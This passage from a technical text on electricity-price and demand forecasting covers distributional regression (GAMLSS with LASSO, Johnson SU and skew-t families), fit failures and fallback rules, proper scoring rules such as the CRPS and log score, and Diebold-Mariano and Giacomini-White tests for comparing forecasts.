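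The LASSO selects variables during the fit. It replaces the regression in step 4 with one that minimizes

Σ w(z − η)² + λ Σ |β|

The second sum penalizes the size of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. The explanatory variables need a common scale, because otherwise the penalty depends on their units. The software fits the model for a range of λ values, often 100 of them, and picks the value with the lowest BIC. It can calculate the BIC from the regression in step 4 or from the full likelihood. Hirsch and colleagues found that the two gave very similar forecasts, but the full likelihood took roughly five to ten times as long.

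Hirsch and Ziel use the adaptive LASSO, which penalizes a coefficient less when its preliminary estimate is large. They model five-minute price changes in the German intraday market and consider the same 30 or so variables for all four equations of the model. For the location, the LASSO kept little besides the latest price change. The scale depended mainly on the steepness of the supply curve and the time until delivery, while tail weight depended mainly on recent price changes and trading activity. No variable helped to predict skewness.

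### Constant or changing shape

Hirsch and colleagues test how many parameters of a Johnson SU distribution should depend on explanatory variables. The first fits use 1,631 days of data, and the training sample grows as the test proceeds. The table gives the CRPS and the root mean square error (RMSE) of the mean forecast, both in euros per MWh.

| Parameters with explanatory variables | CRPS, no penalty | RMSE, no penalty | CRPS, LASSO | RMSE, LASSO | Total time, LASSO |
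|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location only | 2.998 | 6.05 | 2.958 | 6.02 | 116 minutes |
| Location and scale | 2.885 | 7.10 | 2.848 | 6.40 | 225 minutes |
| Location, scale and one shape | 3.024 | 14.98 | 2.822 | 6.98 | 389 minutes |
| All four | 4.217 | 8,584 | 2.821 | 6.97 | 552 minutes |

With the LASSO, letting the scale vary lowers the CRPS by 3.7%, and letting both shape parameters vary lowers it by another 0.9%. Without a penalty, letting the shape parameters vary makes the forecasts worse. The RMSE of the mean is lowest when only the location varies, even with the LASSO.

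The RMSE of 8,584 could come from a single forecast that was wrong by about €970,000. The mean of a Johnson SU is finite but can be extremely large when the tail parameter δ is small. In the earlier example with λ = 10 and γ = −0.5, lowering δ from 1.2 to 0.2 raises the median from 4.3 to 61 and the mean from 6.1 to 16,000,000. Such a failure barely changes the log score, which was 2.979 for this model and 2.940 for the LASSO version.

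Standard theory gives a rough idea of how much data is needed to estimate a changing shape. Suppose the target follows a Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom, and one explanatory variable enters the equations for both σ and τ. With 365 days of data, the variable's estimated effect on σ is significant at the 5% level if a one-standard-deviation change in the variable changes σ by about 13%. For the effect on τ to be significant, the same change has to raise τ by about 66%. With 1,534 days, the thresholds are 6% and 28%. Even a constant τ is hard to estimate from one year of data, with a standard error of about 1.3 degrees of freedom.

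A constant shape is a sensible default for one year of daily data. With several years, a forecaster can try one or two variables in the shape equations, with a penalty, and keep them only if they improve the validation scores.

### Common failures

| Failure | How it shows | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm does not converge | The deviance rises, oscillates or is still falling at the last cycle | Start from a simpler model, take smaller steps |
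| A tail parameter runs to a limit | τ keeps moving in one direction while the deviance hardly changes | Near the Normal limit, use a simpler family; at the heavy-tailed limit, check for ties and outliers, improve the σ equation and set a bound |
| The quantile function fails | Quantiles are missing, infinite or out of order | Widen the numerical search or use a family with a closed formula |
| Shape and scale trade off | σ and τ jump together from day to day, but the central quantiles barely move | Keep the shape constant, lengthen the window or add a penalty |
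| One outlier distorts the fit | Forecasts change abruptly when the outlier enters the window and again when it leaves | Limit extreme explanatory variables, use a robust method |

If the algorithm fails to converge because it overshoots, a step length below 1 helps by applying only part of each update. The gamlss2 manual suggests also lowering the tolerance, since smaller steps change the deviance less and could trigger the stopping rule too soon.

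A tail parameter that drifts towards the Normal limit is mostly harmless. The 99% quantile of Student's t is 2.36 with 100 degrees of freedom and 2.33 with 1,000, a difference that is hard to detect from data. A drift towards very heavy tails is more serious. If exact zeros or other ties are the cause, the likelihood may have no maximum, as explained earlier, and more iterations will not help.

A fit can converge and still be unusable, as Abramova and Bunn's failed quantiles show. A simple check is to put each computed quantile back into the cumulative distribution function, which should return the original probability level.

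A few large errors can indicate either a wide distribution or a heavy-tailed one, which makes scale and tail weight hard to estimate separately. For Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom, the estimates of log σ and the tail parameter τ have a correlation of 0.68. Hirsch and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which the model learns from one new observation at a time. A single extreme price could then justify a change in scale, skewness or tail weight, and the algorithm generally makes the largest change to whichever parameter it updates first.

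The choice of family affects how much an outlier influences the estimate of σ. Under a Normal, an error of ten standard deviations contributes 99 to the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to log σ. Under a t with 5 degrees of freedom, an error of ten times the scale contributes only 4.7, and no error can contribute more than 5. But a heavy-tailed family gives no protection if the extreme value appears the next day as an explanatory variable. Capping the explanatory variables at, say, their 0.5% and 99.5% training quantiles limits this effect. The outcomes used for scoring should not be capped.

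Outliers can worsen forecasts long after they occur, even with a heavy-tailed model. Hirsch and Ziel's skew-t forecasts, for example, did not recover after the extreme prices of March 2020. With a 365-day window, an outlier stays in the training data for a year. *Robust Fitting for Generalized Additive Models for Location, Scale and Shape* (2019) proposes an alternative to maximum likelihood for data with outliers.

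### A fallback rule

A forecaster has to issue a forecast even when the fit fails, so it helps to decide in advance what to do. One possible rule accepts a fit only if it passes four checks:

- The algorithm converged.
- Every parameter is finite, and σ is between one-fifth of its lowest and five times its highest value in the past year.
- The quantiles from 0.1% to 99.9% are finite and in increasing order.
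- The mean and median are within the market's price limits.

If a fit fails any check, the forecaster tries these alternatives in order and uses the first that passes:

1. Fit the same model again from the last accepted coefficients, with a step length of 0.5.
2. Fit it with constant shape parameters.
3. Apply the last accepted coefficients to today's explanatory variables.
4. Use the Normal model with its own equations for μ and σ.

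The numbers in the checks are examples, and the validation data can show whether they reject too many good forecasts. All the checks use information available before the outcome, so the rule works the same way in testing as in daily use. The final scores should include the fallback days. Dropping them would favor the family that fails most often, especially if it tends to fail on volatile days. It also helps to report the number of fallbacks, because if a skewed model uses the Normal on a third of days, its score partly reflects the Normal's performance.

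### Other ways to fit the model

**Boosting** builds the equations in many small steps, each of which improves the fit by slightly changing the effect of one variable. Stopping early leaves out the less useful variables. Boosting can handle more variables than observations. The R package described in *gamboostLSS* (2014) lets the user choose different settings for each distribution parameter, so the shape equations can stop earlier than the others.

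**Bayesian fitting** produces a range of plausible coefficients instead of a single estimate. Averaging the forecast over that range accounts for their uncertainty, which matters most for poorly estimated tails. Priors also keep the shape parameters away from extreme values. The R package bamlss supports all the families in gamlss.dist, but it can be slow. Ziel timed a LASSO fit of a Normal model with 1,000 observations and 50 candidate variables in each equation. It took about 0.3 seconds with gamlss.lasso, an add-on to gamlss, 20 seconds with bamlss and 70 seconds with TensorFlow Probability.

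**The gamlss2 package** keeps RS and CG but allows more than four parameters and accepts other methods in step 4, including regression trees and neural networks. To add a new family, a user only has to supply its density, because the software can approximate the slopes and curvatures numerically. The package's function for finding a suitable family compares models without explanatory variables, so it has the same weakness as Abramova and Bunn's shortlist.

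**Online updating** saves time by not refitting the model to all past data. Hirsch and colleagues store only two summaries for each parameter, a matrix G and a vector h, from which the software can calculate the regression coefficients. When a new day arrives with explanatory variables x, weight w and working response z, the updates are

G_new = (1 − f) × G_old + w × x xᵀ

h_new = (1 − f) × h_old + w × x z

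The forget factor f makes old data count for less. With f = 1/365, the effective sample is about one year. The result only approximates a full refit, because the algorithm cannot recalculate the weights of past observations.

For the Johnson SU with all four parameters varying and a LASSO penalty, online updating cut the total time from 552 to 5.4 minutes, but raised the CRPS from 2.821 to 2.855 and the RMSE from 6.97 to 8.99. With f = 1/365, the online RMSE fell to 6.13, while the CRPS stayed almost the same. Without a penalty, the online version failed, with an RMSE above 10,000. Hirsch and colleagues warn that if the location equation adapts too quickly, it follows the noise and makes the estimated scale too small. *Online Multivariate Regularized Distributional Regression for High-dimensional Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (Hirsch, 2025) extends the method to all 24 hours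 of a day and the dependence between them.

Neural networks can output the distribution parameters directly. Training maximizes the likelihood over the whole network, so it does not need the separate regressions of the RS algorithm. Ziel recommends direct maximization of the likelihood for very heavy tails, arguing that methods using least squares need a finite variance. This requirement is too strict for Student's t, because RS applies least squares to the working response, which stays bounded for μ and σ even when the target has infinite variance.

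In *Neural Additive Models for Location Scale and Shape*, Thielmann, Kneib and colleagues (2024) use a separate small network for each explanatory variable and add up the outputs, so a user can still plot each variable's effect on each parameter. On 3,000 simulated observations from a Johnson SU distribution, their model had a negative log-likelihood of 326, compared with 370 for GAMLSS (lower is better). Across several real datasets, the better of their two versions had an average rank of 1.6 out of ten models by log-likelihood, while gamboostLSS averaged 4.2 and GAMLSS 4.5. However, they fitted all models to the real data without an intercept, which may have put GAMLSS at a disadvantage. The real data were also on subjects such as house prices and insurance costs, not time series.

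Hirsch and colleagues quote results for a published group of four neural networks that forecast electricity prices with Johnson SU outputs. The group's CRPS on the German data was 2.695, better than that of any of their own Johnson SU models. It took about 180 minutes to run, not counting tuning.

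## Scoring the competing forecasts

Each fitted model gives a predictive distribution for each test day, but there is only one outcome to judge them by. A scoring rule turns a distribution and an outcome into a number, and the forecaster compares each model's average score over the test period. In this section lower scores are better, although some papers reverse the sign.

### What makes a score proper

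Let S(F, y) be the score of forecast F when the outcome is y. The score is proper if, whatever the true distribution G,

E_G[S(G, Y)] ≤ E_G[S(F, Y)] for every forecast F

A score is proper if no forecast does better on average than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the systematic use of such scores to meteorologists, economists and psychologists in the 1970s.

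A forecaster can get a better score by misreporting if the scoring rule is improper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) show this in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* with 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast is a Normal centered on the average of five runs of a weather model, with a standard deviation r times that of the runs. The runs understate the uncertainty, so r should be above 1. But if the score is the forecast density at the outcome, where higher is better, the best r is 0.05, which gives a forecast with almost no uncertainty.

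Squared error of the mean is proper but not strictly proper. If the forecast mean is m, its expected value is

E[(Y − m)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − m)²

Squared error depends on the forecast only through its mean, m. A Normal, a Student's t and a skewed gamma that all have a mean of €30 get the same squared error every day, so this score cannot distinguish between their shapes. It can still show that a family's estimated mean is unreliable, as it did for the unpenalized Johnson SU in the previous section.

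### Log score, CRPS and pinball loss

The log score uses only the density at the outcome:

LogS(F, y) = −log f(y)

For a Normal forecast, with z = (y − μ)/σ, it equals log σ + ½ log(2π) + z²/2.

The continuous ranked probability score uses the whole cumulative distribution:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(x) − 1{x ≥ y}]² dx = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

The term 1{x ≥ y} is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The CRPS has the same units as the target, and for a point forecast it is the absolute error. For a Normal forecast it has a closed form:

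CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

where φ is the standard Normal density. If a family has no such formula, the forecaster can estimate the two expectations from simulated draws. That requires a finite mean, so it fails for a skew-t with τ at or below 1.

The pinball loss grades a single quantile. If q is the forecast quantile at level p,

PL_p(q, y) = p(y − q) if y ≥ q

PL_p(q, y) = (1 − p)(q − y) if y < q

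At the 90% level, an outcome €10 above the quantile costs 9 and an outcome €10 below it costs 1. The CRPS is twice the integral of this loss over all levels:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ PL_p(F⁻¹(p), y) dp

The CRPS is twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels, which is easy to check for a point forecast m. All its quantiles equal m, so if y is above m, the loss at level p is p(y − m). The average over p is half of y − m, and doubling it gives the absolute error, which is the CRPS of a point forecast. An average pinball loss over many levels is therefore about half the CRPS, which matters when comparing numbers from different papers. Some papers, such as *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (Holzmann and Klar, 2017), include the factor of 2 in the quantile score itself.

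Suppose the forecast for the battery owner's spread is Normal with mean €30 and standard deviation €20, and the outcome is €50. The log score is 4.41 and the CRPS is €12.05. The pinball loss is €10 for the median, €4.56 for the 10% quantile and €0.56 for the 90% quantile.

### When the scores disagree

Suppose an outcome lies six standard deviations above the mean. One forecast is a standard Normal, and the other is a Student's t with 4 degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance.

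| Forecast | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 18.9 | 5.44 |
| Student's t | 8.0 | 5.48 |

The t has a far better log score because its density at the outcome is about 55,000 times that of the Normal. The Normal has a slightly better CRPS. The outcome is so far from the center that E|X − y| is almost exactly 6 for both forecasts, so the difference comes from the subtracted term, ½ E|X − X′|. This term is 0.56 for the Normal and 0.52 for the t, whose draws mostly lie closer together.

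This is one day's result. If outcomes really follow the t distribution, the t forecast has the better average CRPS and log score, because both scores are strictly proper. The Normal forecast's average CRPS is 0.9% higher, and its average log score is 0.084 higher. When outcomes are Normal, a Normal forecast whose standard deviation is 20% too large also raises the CRPS by 0.9%, but it raises the log score by only 0.030. So, relative to the error in spread, the log score penalizes the error in shape much more than the CRPS does. A skewed or heavy-tailed family that improves the CRPS by 1% may therefore be correcting a serious error in the tails.

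Strictly proper scores agree on the best forecast when the true distribution is among the candidates, but it seldom is, and then they can disagree. In the air-pressure example, the best multiple r was 2.41 under the log score and 1.62 under the CRPS. Gneiting and Raftery explain that the five runs nearly coincided on some days, which made the forecast extremely narrow, and that the log score is very sensitive to such cases. They therefore consider the CRPS an attractive alternative. However, the 90% intervals reached their nominal coverage only at r = 2.11, so they were too narrow at r = 1.62, the best value under the CRPS.

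Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, vary the score continuously by raising the absolute differences in the CRPS formula to a power β. A β of 1 gives the CRPS, and a β of 2 gives the squared error of the mean. They compare five artificial point forecasts, including one that is wrong by 0.1 everywhere and another that is exactly right except for an error of 2 in a small region. The forecast with the large error ranks first when β is 0.2. When β is 2, it ranks fourth and the forecast with small errors everywhere ranks first. Both rankings are valid because they reflect different views of how bad one large error is compared with many small ones.

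The scores can disagree, so a forecaster who picks one after seeing the test results can often find one that favors the preferred model. The forecaster should therefore choose the main score beforehand, and choose it to suit the decision. If the decision depends on one quantile, such as a battery owner's price limit or a shop's stock level, the pinball loss for that quantile is suitable. The CRPS suits a user who cares about the whole range of outcomes and whose losses grow roughly with the size of the error. The log score suits a user who needs good probabilities for all outcomes, including rare ones. The other scores can go in a supporting table.

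The same goes for the treatment of extreme log scores. Leaving the worst days out of the average, as some analysts have considered, removes many of the days on which a light-tailed forecast does worst.

### Scoring forecasts of exact zeros

The CRPS and pinball loss need only the cumulative distribution or its quantiles, so they can compare a forecast that has a point mass at zero with one that does not. For example, the earlier spare part has zero demand on 30% of days, and its Normal forecast has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. A competing two-part forecast has the same overall mean and standard deviation, but combines a 30% probability of zero demand with a gamma distribution for positive demand. On a day with no demand, the CRPS is 1.20 for the Normal forecast and 0.92 for the two-part forecast.

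If the two-part forecast is correct, the Normal's average CRPS over all days is only about 3% higher, even though it assigns zero probability to a value of exactly 0. A forecaster who cares about the zeros should therefore also score them separately, for example with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability of a zero and the result (1 for a zero, 0 otherwise). The average Brier score here would be 0.30 for the Normal and 0.21 for the two-part forecast.

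Log scores do not allow this comparison, because on a zero day the two-part forecast reports a probability and the Normal reports a density. Suppose a price stays exactly the same. The two-part forecast gave that a probability of 0.35, so its log score is 1.05. The Normal forecast had a mean of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 1%, and its log score depends on the units:

| Unit of the price change | Normal density at zero | Log score |
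|---|---|---|
| Fractions (1% = 0.01) | 35.2 | −3.56 |
| Percent | 0.352 | 1.04 |
| Basis points (1% = 100) | 0.00352 | 5.65 |

The Normal scores much better than the competing forecast when price changes are measured in fractions, the same in percent, and much worse in basis points. On days when the price moves, both forecasts are scored by their densities, so changing the units shifts both scores equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

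A forecaster can also exploit this weakness with a continuous distribution. Putting 1% of the probability in a narrow spike at zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0001 percentage points, lowers the log score for an unchanged price from 1.04 to −3.69 and raises it by at most 0.01 on other days. Making the spike ten times narrower lowers the score for an unchanged price by another 2.3. According to Gneiting and Raftery, this problem arose in a forecasting competition in 2005.

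A forecaster who still wants a log score can treat each recorded value as a range, as Fernández and Steel proposed for fitting, and score the probability of that range. With data rounded to 0.1%, the Normal forecast gives an unchanged price a probability of 3.5%, for a score of 3.35. If the continuous part of the two-part forecast is the Normal from the earlier price example, with mean 0.84% and standard deviation 1%, the probability is 36.8% and the score is 1.00. Both scores are now based on probabilities, which don't change with the units. Ordinary log scores are also comparable when all the competing forecasts have a probability mass at zero.

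### Giving the tails more weight

An average over the whole distribution can hide an error that matters to users exposed to extremes. The table shows how much a Normal forecast loses when outcomes follow a Student's t with 4 degrees of freedom and the same mean and variance.

| Score | Expected loss of the Normal relative to the t |
|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.9% higher |
| Pinball loss, 97.5% quantile | practically equal |
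| Pinball loss, 99% quantile | 2% higher |
| Pinball loss, 99.9% quantile | 47% higher |

The CRPS is a poor guide for a company that holds reserves against the worst day in a thousand. But scoring forecasts of the 99.9% quantile takes a lot of data. In a test of 383 days, we would expect only 0.4 outcomes above the true 99.9% quantile, so the average quantile loss depends largely on whether one occurs.

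Many studies report the pinball loss for the 99 quantiles from 1% to 99%. These losses don't assess the forecast below the 1% quantile or above the 99% quantile. Two forecasts that share those 99 quantiles get identical scores, even if the 99.9% quantile is €200 in one and €2,000 in the other.

Weighted versions of the CRPS emphasize a whole region instead of one quantile:

Threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(x) [F(x) − 1{x ≥ y}]² dx

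Quantile-weighted CRPS = 2 ∫₀¹ v(p) PL_p(F⁻¹(p), y) dp

The forecaster chooses the non-negative weights w or v. To concentrate on price spikes, w could be 1 above €300 and 0 below. If the price then stays below €300, the score is the integral of (1 − F(x))² from €300 upwards, so a forecast that exaggerates the risk of a spike gets a worse score on every day without one. If the quantile weight v is 1 above the 95% level and 0 below, the score instead covers the top 5% of each forecast's own distribution, whatever prices that includes.

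The censored likelihood score does the same for the log score. It equals −log f(y) when the outcome y falls in the region of interest. Otherwise, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes outside the region.

Researchers disagree about how much such weighting helps. In the simulations in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) find that the ordinary log score often identifies the better of two forecasts at least as well as a weighted score. One reason is that the unweighted score uses all the data, whereas few observations fall in the tail. Holzmann and Klar reply that a user may want a forecast that is good in one region even if it is poor elsewhere, and an unweighted score can lead the user to reject it. In their comparison of forecasts for Deutsche Bank's share returns, a t and a skew-t did about equally well overall, but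 the skew-t was better for losses and the t for gains. That supports weighting when the user has a reason to care more about one side, as a risk manager does about losses.

The threshold, like the score, needs to be fixed in advance. In *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019) simulate a case in which the ranking of two imperfect forecasts reverses as the threshold rises. A forecaster who could choose the threshold afterwards could present whichever result looked better.

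### Why grading only extreme days misleads

Judging forecasts of extremes only on the days when an extreme occurred rewards the wrong forecaster, although this seems simpler. Lerch and colleagues simulate 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a Normal distribution with variance 2/3 and a mean that varies from case to case with variance 1/3. The perfect forecaster knows each mean. The unconditional forecaster always issues a standard Normal, which is the correct distribution for the pooled outcomes. The extremist knows each mean but adds 2.5 to it.

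| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | Log score, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes | Log score, top 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 2.30 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 3.03 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 5.90 | 0.79 | 1.88 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores by far the worst overall but the best on the top 5% of outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS, with the same cutoff of 1.64, ranks the perfect forecaster first again because it also counts the cases in which nothing extreme happened.

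The algebra is short. Keeping only some outcomes amounts to multiplying the score by a weight w(y), which is 1 for those outcomes and 0 for the rest. If g is the true density, the forecast density with the best expected log score is then

f(y) = w(y)g(y) / ∫ w(x)g(x) dx

If the evaluation includes only days when the price exceeded €300, the best strategy is to forecast a price above €300 every day, because false alarms on the other days don't count.

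The same bias can enter less visibly. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes it in retail, where managers ask about the forecast after the strawberries have sold out by midday. Sorting forecasts into groups by actual sales is enough to cause it. Even with calibrated forecasts, items in the best-selling group will tend to have sold more than forecast, because unexpectedly high sales helped put them there.

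Forecasters can safely select days using information available beforehand. For instance, they could compare models on all days for which the weather service had predicted a heatwave, whether or not prices then rose. The selection should not depend on each model's own forecast, because every model should be scored on the same days.

### What average scores cannot tell about tails

Even a proper score computed over all the days has limited power to identify the tail. Taillardat and colleagues derive the expected CRPS when both the outcomes and the forecast follow Pareto distributions, which have power-law tails. If the true scale is 1 and the tail parameter is 0.1, the 99.9% quantile is 10.0. A forecast that halves both parameters puts this quantile at 4.1, and one that multiplies both by 1.63 puts it at 20.9. Their formula gives both forecasts an expected CRPS of 0.68, compared with 0.58 for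 the true distribution, although the second forecast implies a reserve five times as large as the first.

Taillardat and colleagues also prove a more general result for the CRPS, weighted or unweighted. For any true distribution, a forecast with a different kind of tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) extends this result to all proper scores.

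The idea behind the proof is to mix a tiny amount of a heavy-tailed distribution into the true one. For the log score it takes one line. Let g be the true density and h a heavy-tailed one, and let the forecast be

f(y) = (1 − λ)g(y) + λh(y)

Since f(y) is at least (1 − λ)g(y), the forecast's log score can exceed that of the truth by at most −log(1 − λ). If the truth is a standard Normal, h is the scaled t with 4 degrees of freedom and λ is 0.001, the excess is at most 0.001 per day. Yet the forecast has the power tail of the t far enough out, and the chance of an outcome beyond six standard deviations is about one in 940,000 under the forecast, compared with one in 507 million under the truth. As λ shrinks towards zero, so does the bound on the excess, but the forecast keeps its power tail.

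Scores can still help in choosing between particular families, despite the proofs. A plain Normal and a t with 4 degrees of freedom differ by 0.084 in expected log score, which is detectable with enough data. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) points out that the log score often distinguishes between tail structures in practice. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) argues that expected scores remain valuable unless the user cares only about the limiting behavior of the tail. However, if a Johnson SU and a skew-t agree out to ten standard deviations, a better average score is no evidence about how the tail behaves at twenty. A forecaster who needs to know that has to rely on assumptions about the tail or on physical and legal limits.

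### Several series and whole paths

The CRPS and pinball loss are in the units of the target, so a plain average over several series depends mostly on those with the largest values. If the average CRPS is €10 for one series and €0.10 for another, improving the first by 5% outweighs doubling the second. If all series matter equally, the forecaster can divide each series' scores by a fixed measure of its scale from the training data, such as the loss of a constant historical quantile, which Damato and colleagues used for retail demand. The score remains proper because the divisor depends on neither the forecast nor the test outcomes.

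Dividing each day's score by a benchmark's score for the same day has the same effect as weighting by outcome, because the divisor depends on the outcome. According to Gneiting and Raftery, even the usual skill score, which compares the forecast's average score with the benchmark's over the whole test period, is generally improper. For the Brier score, at least, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

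Differences in log score between continuous forecasts need no rescaling, because a change of units adds the same constant to both scores. For the same reason, a percentage improvement in the log score is meaningless. Changing the units from euros to cents, for example, adds 4.6 to every score, which changes the percentage improvement but not the difference.

All these scores evaluate the forecast of one value at a time. The energy score evaluates the forecast of a whole path, such as tomorrow's 24 hourly prices. It replaces the absolute differences in the CRPS formula with distances between vectors, so it also reflects how prices in different hours move together.

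## Testing whether the score difference is chance

Over any set of test days, one forecast will have the better average score, even if the two are equally good in the long run. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) gives the example of two inflation forecasts with mean squared errors of 1.80 and 1.92. The difference may be due to chance. The standard way to check is the Diebold-Mariano test, introduced in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (Diebold and Mariano, 1995). It works with almost any score, including the log score, the CRPS and the pinball loss.

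### The Diebold-Mariano statistic

For each test day t, subtract the skewed model's score from the Normal's:

d_t = S(Normal forecast, y_t) − S(skewed forecast, y_t)

Lower scores are better, so a positive d_t means that the skewed model did better that day. The null hypothesis is that the expected difference is zero. Let d̄ be the average over T days, and let γ_j be the covariance between differences j days apart, so that γ₀ is the variance. Then

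Var(d̄) = (1/T) × [γ₀ + 2 Σ (1 − j/T) γ_j], with j running from 1 to T − 1

In a long test, the expression in square brackets approaches ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …), the long-run variance. Dividing the average by its estimated standard error gives the statistic:

DM = d̄ / (ω̂/√T)

If the null hypothesis is true, DM is approximately standard Normal, because it is based on an average over many days. The forecast errors can have any shape. The test assumes that the score differences have a constant mean and a finite variance, and that their covariances depend only on the number of days between them and shrink quickly toward zero as that number grows.

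Diebold points out that these assumptions apply to the score differences, not to each model's scores. If a market crisis adds the same amount to both scores, their difference stays the same. But a crisis can change which model is better, so he recommends plotting the differences and checking them for trends and breaks.

Suppose the test has 383 days, the log scores differ by 0.06 on average, and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.6. If the days are independent, the standard error is 0.6/√383 = 0.031 and the statistic is 1.96.

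### The small-sample correction

The original test rejects a true null hypothesis too often in small samples. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed a correction, which two of them restate in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017). For forecasts h steps ahead, it multiplies the statistic by

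√[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T]

and takes critical values from Student's t with T − 1 degrees of freedom. For one-step forecasts the factor is √((T − 1)/T). If the days are independent, the result is the ordinary t statistic for a mean. Software that divides by T − 1 when it computes the variance has already made this adjustment.

With 383 days, the correction lowers the statistic only from 1.957 to 1.954, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.026 and a two-sided one of 0.051. Only the one-sided value is below 5%, so the forecaster has to decide before seeing the scores whether to test for a difference in either direction or only for an improvement. The correction matters much more with 16 forecasts made six steps ahead, where it multiplies the statistic by 0.66.

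Ciarreta and colleagues give the one-step factor as √((T + 1)/T), which raises the statistic instead of lowering it. They have about 1,100 forecasts for each hour, so the mistake changes the statistic by about 0.1%.

### When good days come in runs

Score differences are often correlated from one day to the next. For example, a skewed model may do better throughout a windy week. If the differences follow a first-order autoregression with correlation ρ, then γ_j = γ₀ρ^j and the sum has a simple form:

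ω² = γ₀ × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, the variance of the average is 1.3/0.7 = 1.86 times as large as it would be if the days were independent, so the result is no longer significant at the 5% level.

| | Independent days | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| Statistic | 1.96 | 1.44 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.026 | 0.076 |
| 95% interval for the mean difference | −0.0003 to 0.120 | −0.022 to 0.142 |
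| Equivalent number of independent days | 383 | 206 |

In practice the forecaster has to estimate the covariances. A common choice is the Bartlett estimator, which gives less weight to longer lags:

ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2 Σ (1 − j/(m + 1)) γ̂_j, with j running from 1 to m

The variance estimate can never be negative, but it is too low if m is too small. In the example, m = 5 would typically give a statistic of about 1.52 instead of 1.44. Diebold notes that any regression package can do the calculation by regressing d_t on a constant with autocorrelation-robust standard errors.

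Diebold and Mariano suggested estimating the variance using h − 1 lags with equal weights, because the errors of an optimal h-step forecast are uncorrelated beyond that. Harvey and colleagues show that this estimate can be negative when h is above 1. For six-step forecasts, it was negative in about 20% of simulations with 16 forecasts and in over 40% with 8.

For one-step forecasts, h − 1 is zero, so Ciarreta and colleagues make no adjustment for autocorrelation. But real forecasts are not optimal, and Harvey and colleagues add that volatility clustering in the errors makes the score differences autocorrelated. If ρ is 0.3 and the forecaster ignores it, a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis about 15% of the time. The autocorrelations of d_t are therefore worth checking even for one-day-ahead forecasts.

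### Forecasts or models

Diebold stresses that the test is for comparing forecasts, not models. To check whether a variable's distribution is skewed, he recommends methods that use the full sample, such as likelihood-ratio tests or BIC, because holding back test data wastes information. But a forecaster usually wants to know which model will give better forecasts when its coefficients are estimated from limited data. A correct model with many coefficients can then forecast worse than a simpler, slightly wrong one.

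This distinction matters most for nested models, where one is a special case of the other. The Normal is a limiting case of the Johnson SU and of most skew-t families. If the outcomes are Normal given the explanatory variables, the two models' forecasts converge as the estimation sample grows. The average score difference and its standard error then both shrink to zero, and their ratio need not follow a Normal distribution.

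With a limited sample, however, the larger model does worse because it estimates unneeded coefficients. By the usual large-sample approximation, each one raises the expected log score by 1/(2n), where n is the number of days in the estimation window. Ten of them in a 365-day window raise it by about 0.014. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, adjust the squared errors for this noise. This helps test whether the extra variables have any predictive power, but the noise still makes the larger model's forecasts worse.

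Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, test the whole forecasting method, including the model, estimation method and window length. They cap the window length while the number of test days grows, so the estimation noise never disappears. The test then works for nested and non-nested models, and for Bayesian and other estimation methods, but it does not cover an expanding window, which uses all past data. A rolling window is therefore convenient for both testing and forecasting when choosing between a Normal and a skewed family.

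### Predicting which forecast will win

Giacomini and White also propose a stricter null hypothesis, that nothing known today helps to predict which forecast will score better tomorrow. To test it for one-step forecasts:

1. Choose q variables known at the time of the forecast, such as a constant and the latest score difference.
2. Multiply each of them by the next day's score difference.
3. Regress the number 1 on these q products, without an intercept.
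4. Multiply the uncentered R² by the number of test days, and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom.

Under this null hypothesis the differences are uncorrelated over time, so the test needs no autocorrelation adjustment. In the example with ρ = 0.3, the statistic would be about 30, far above the 5% critical value of 5.99 for two variables. So the forecaster can't be confident that either model is better on average, but can predict to some extent which will do better tomorrow. Giacomini and White suggest regressing the score difference on the chosen variables and using whichever forecast has the lower predicted score. This rule is a new forecasting method, so it needs its own test on later data.

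### Likelihood-ratio tests

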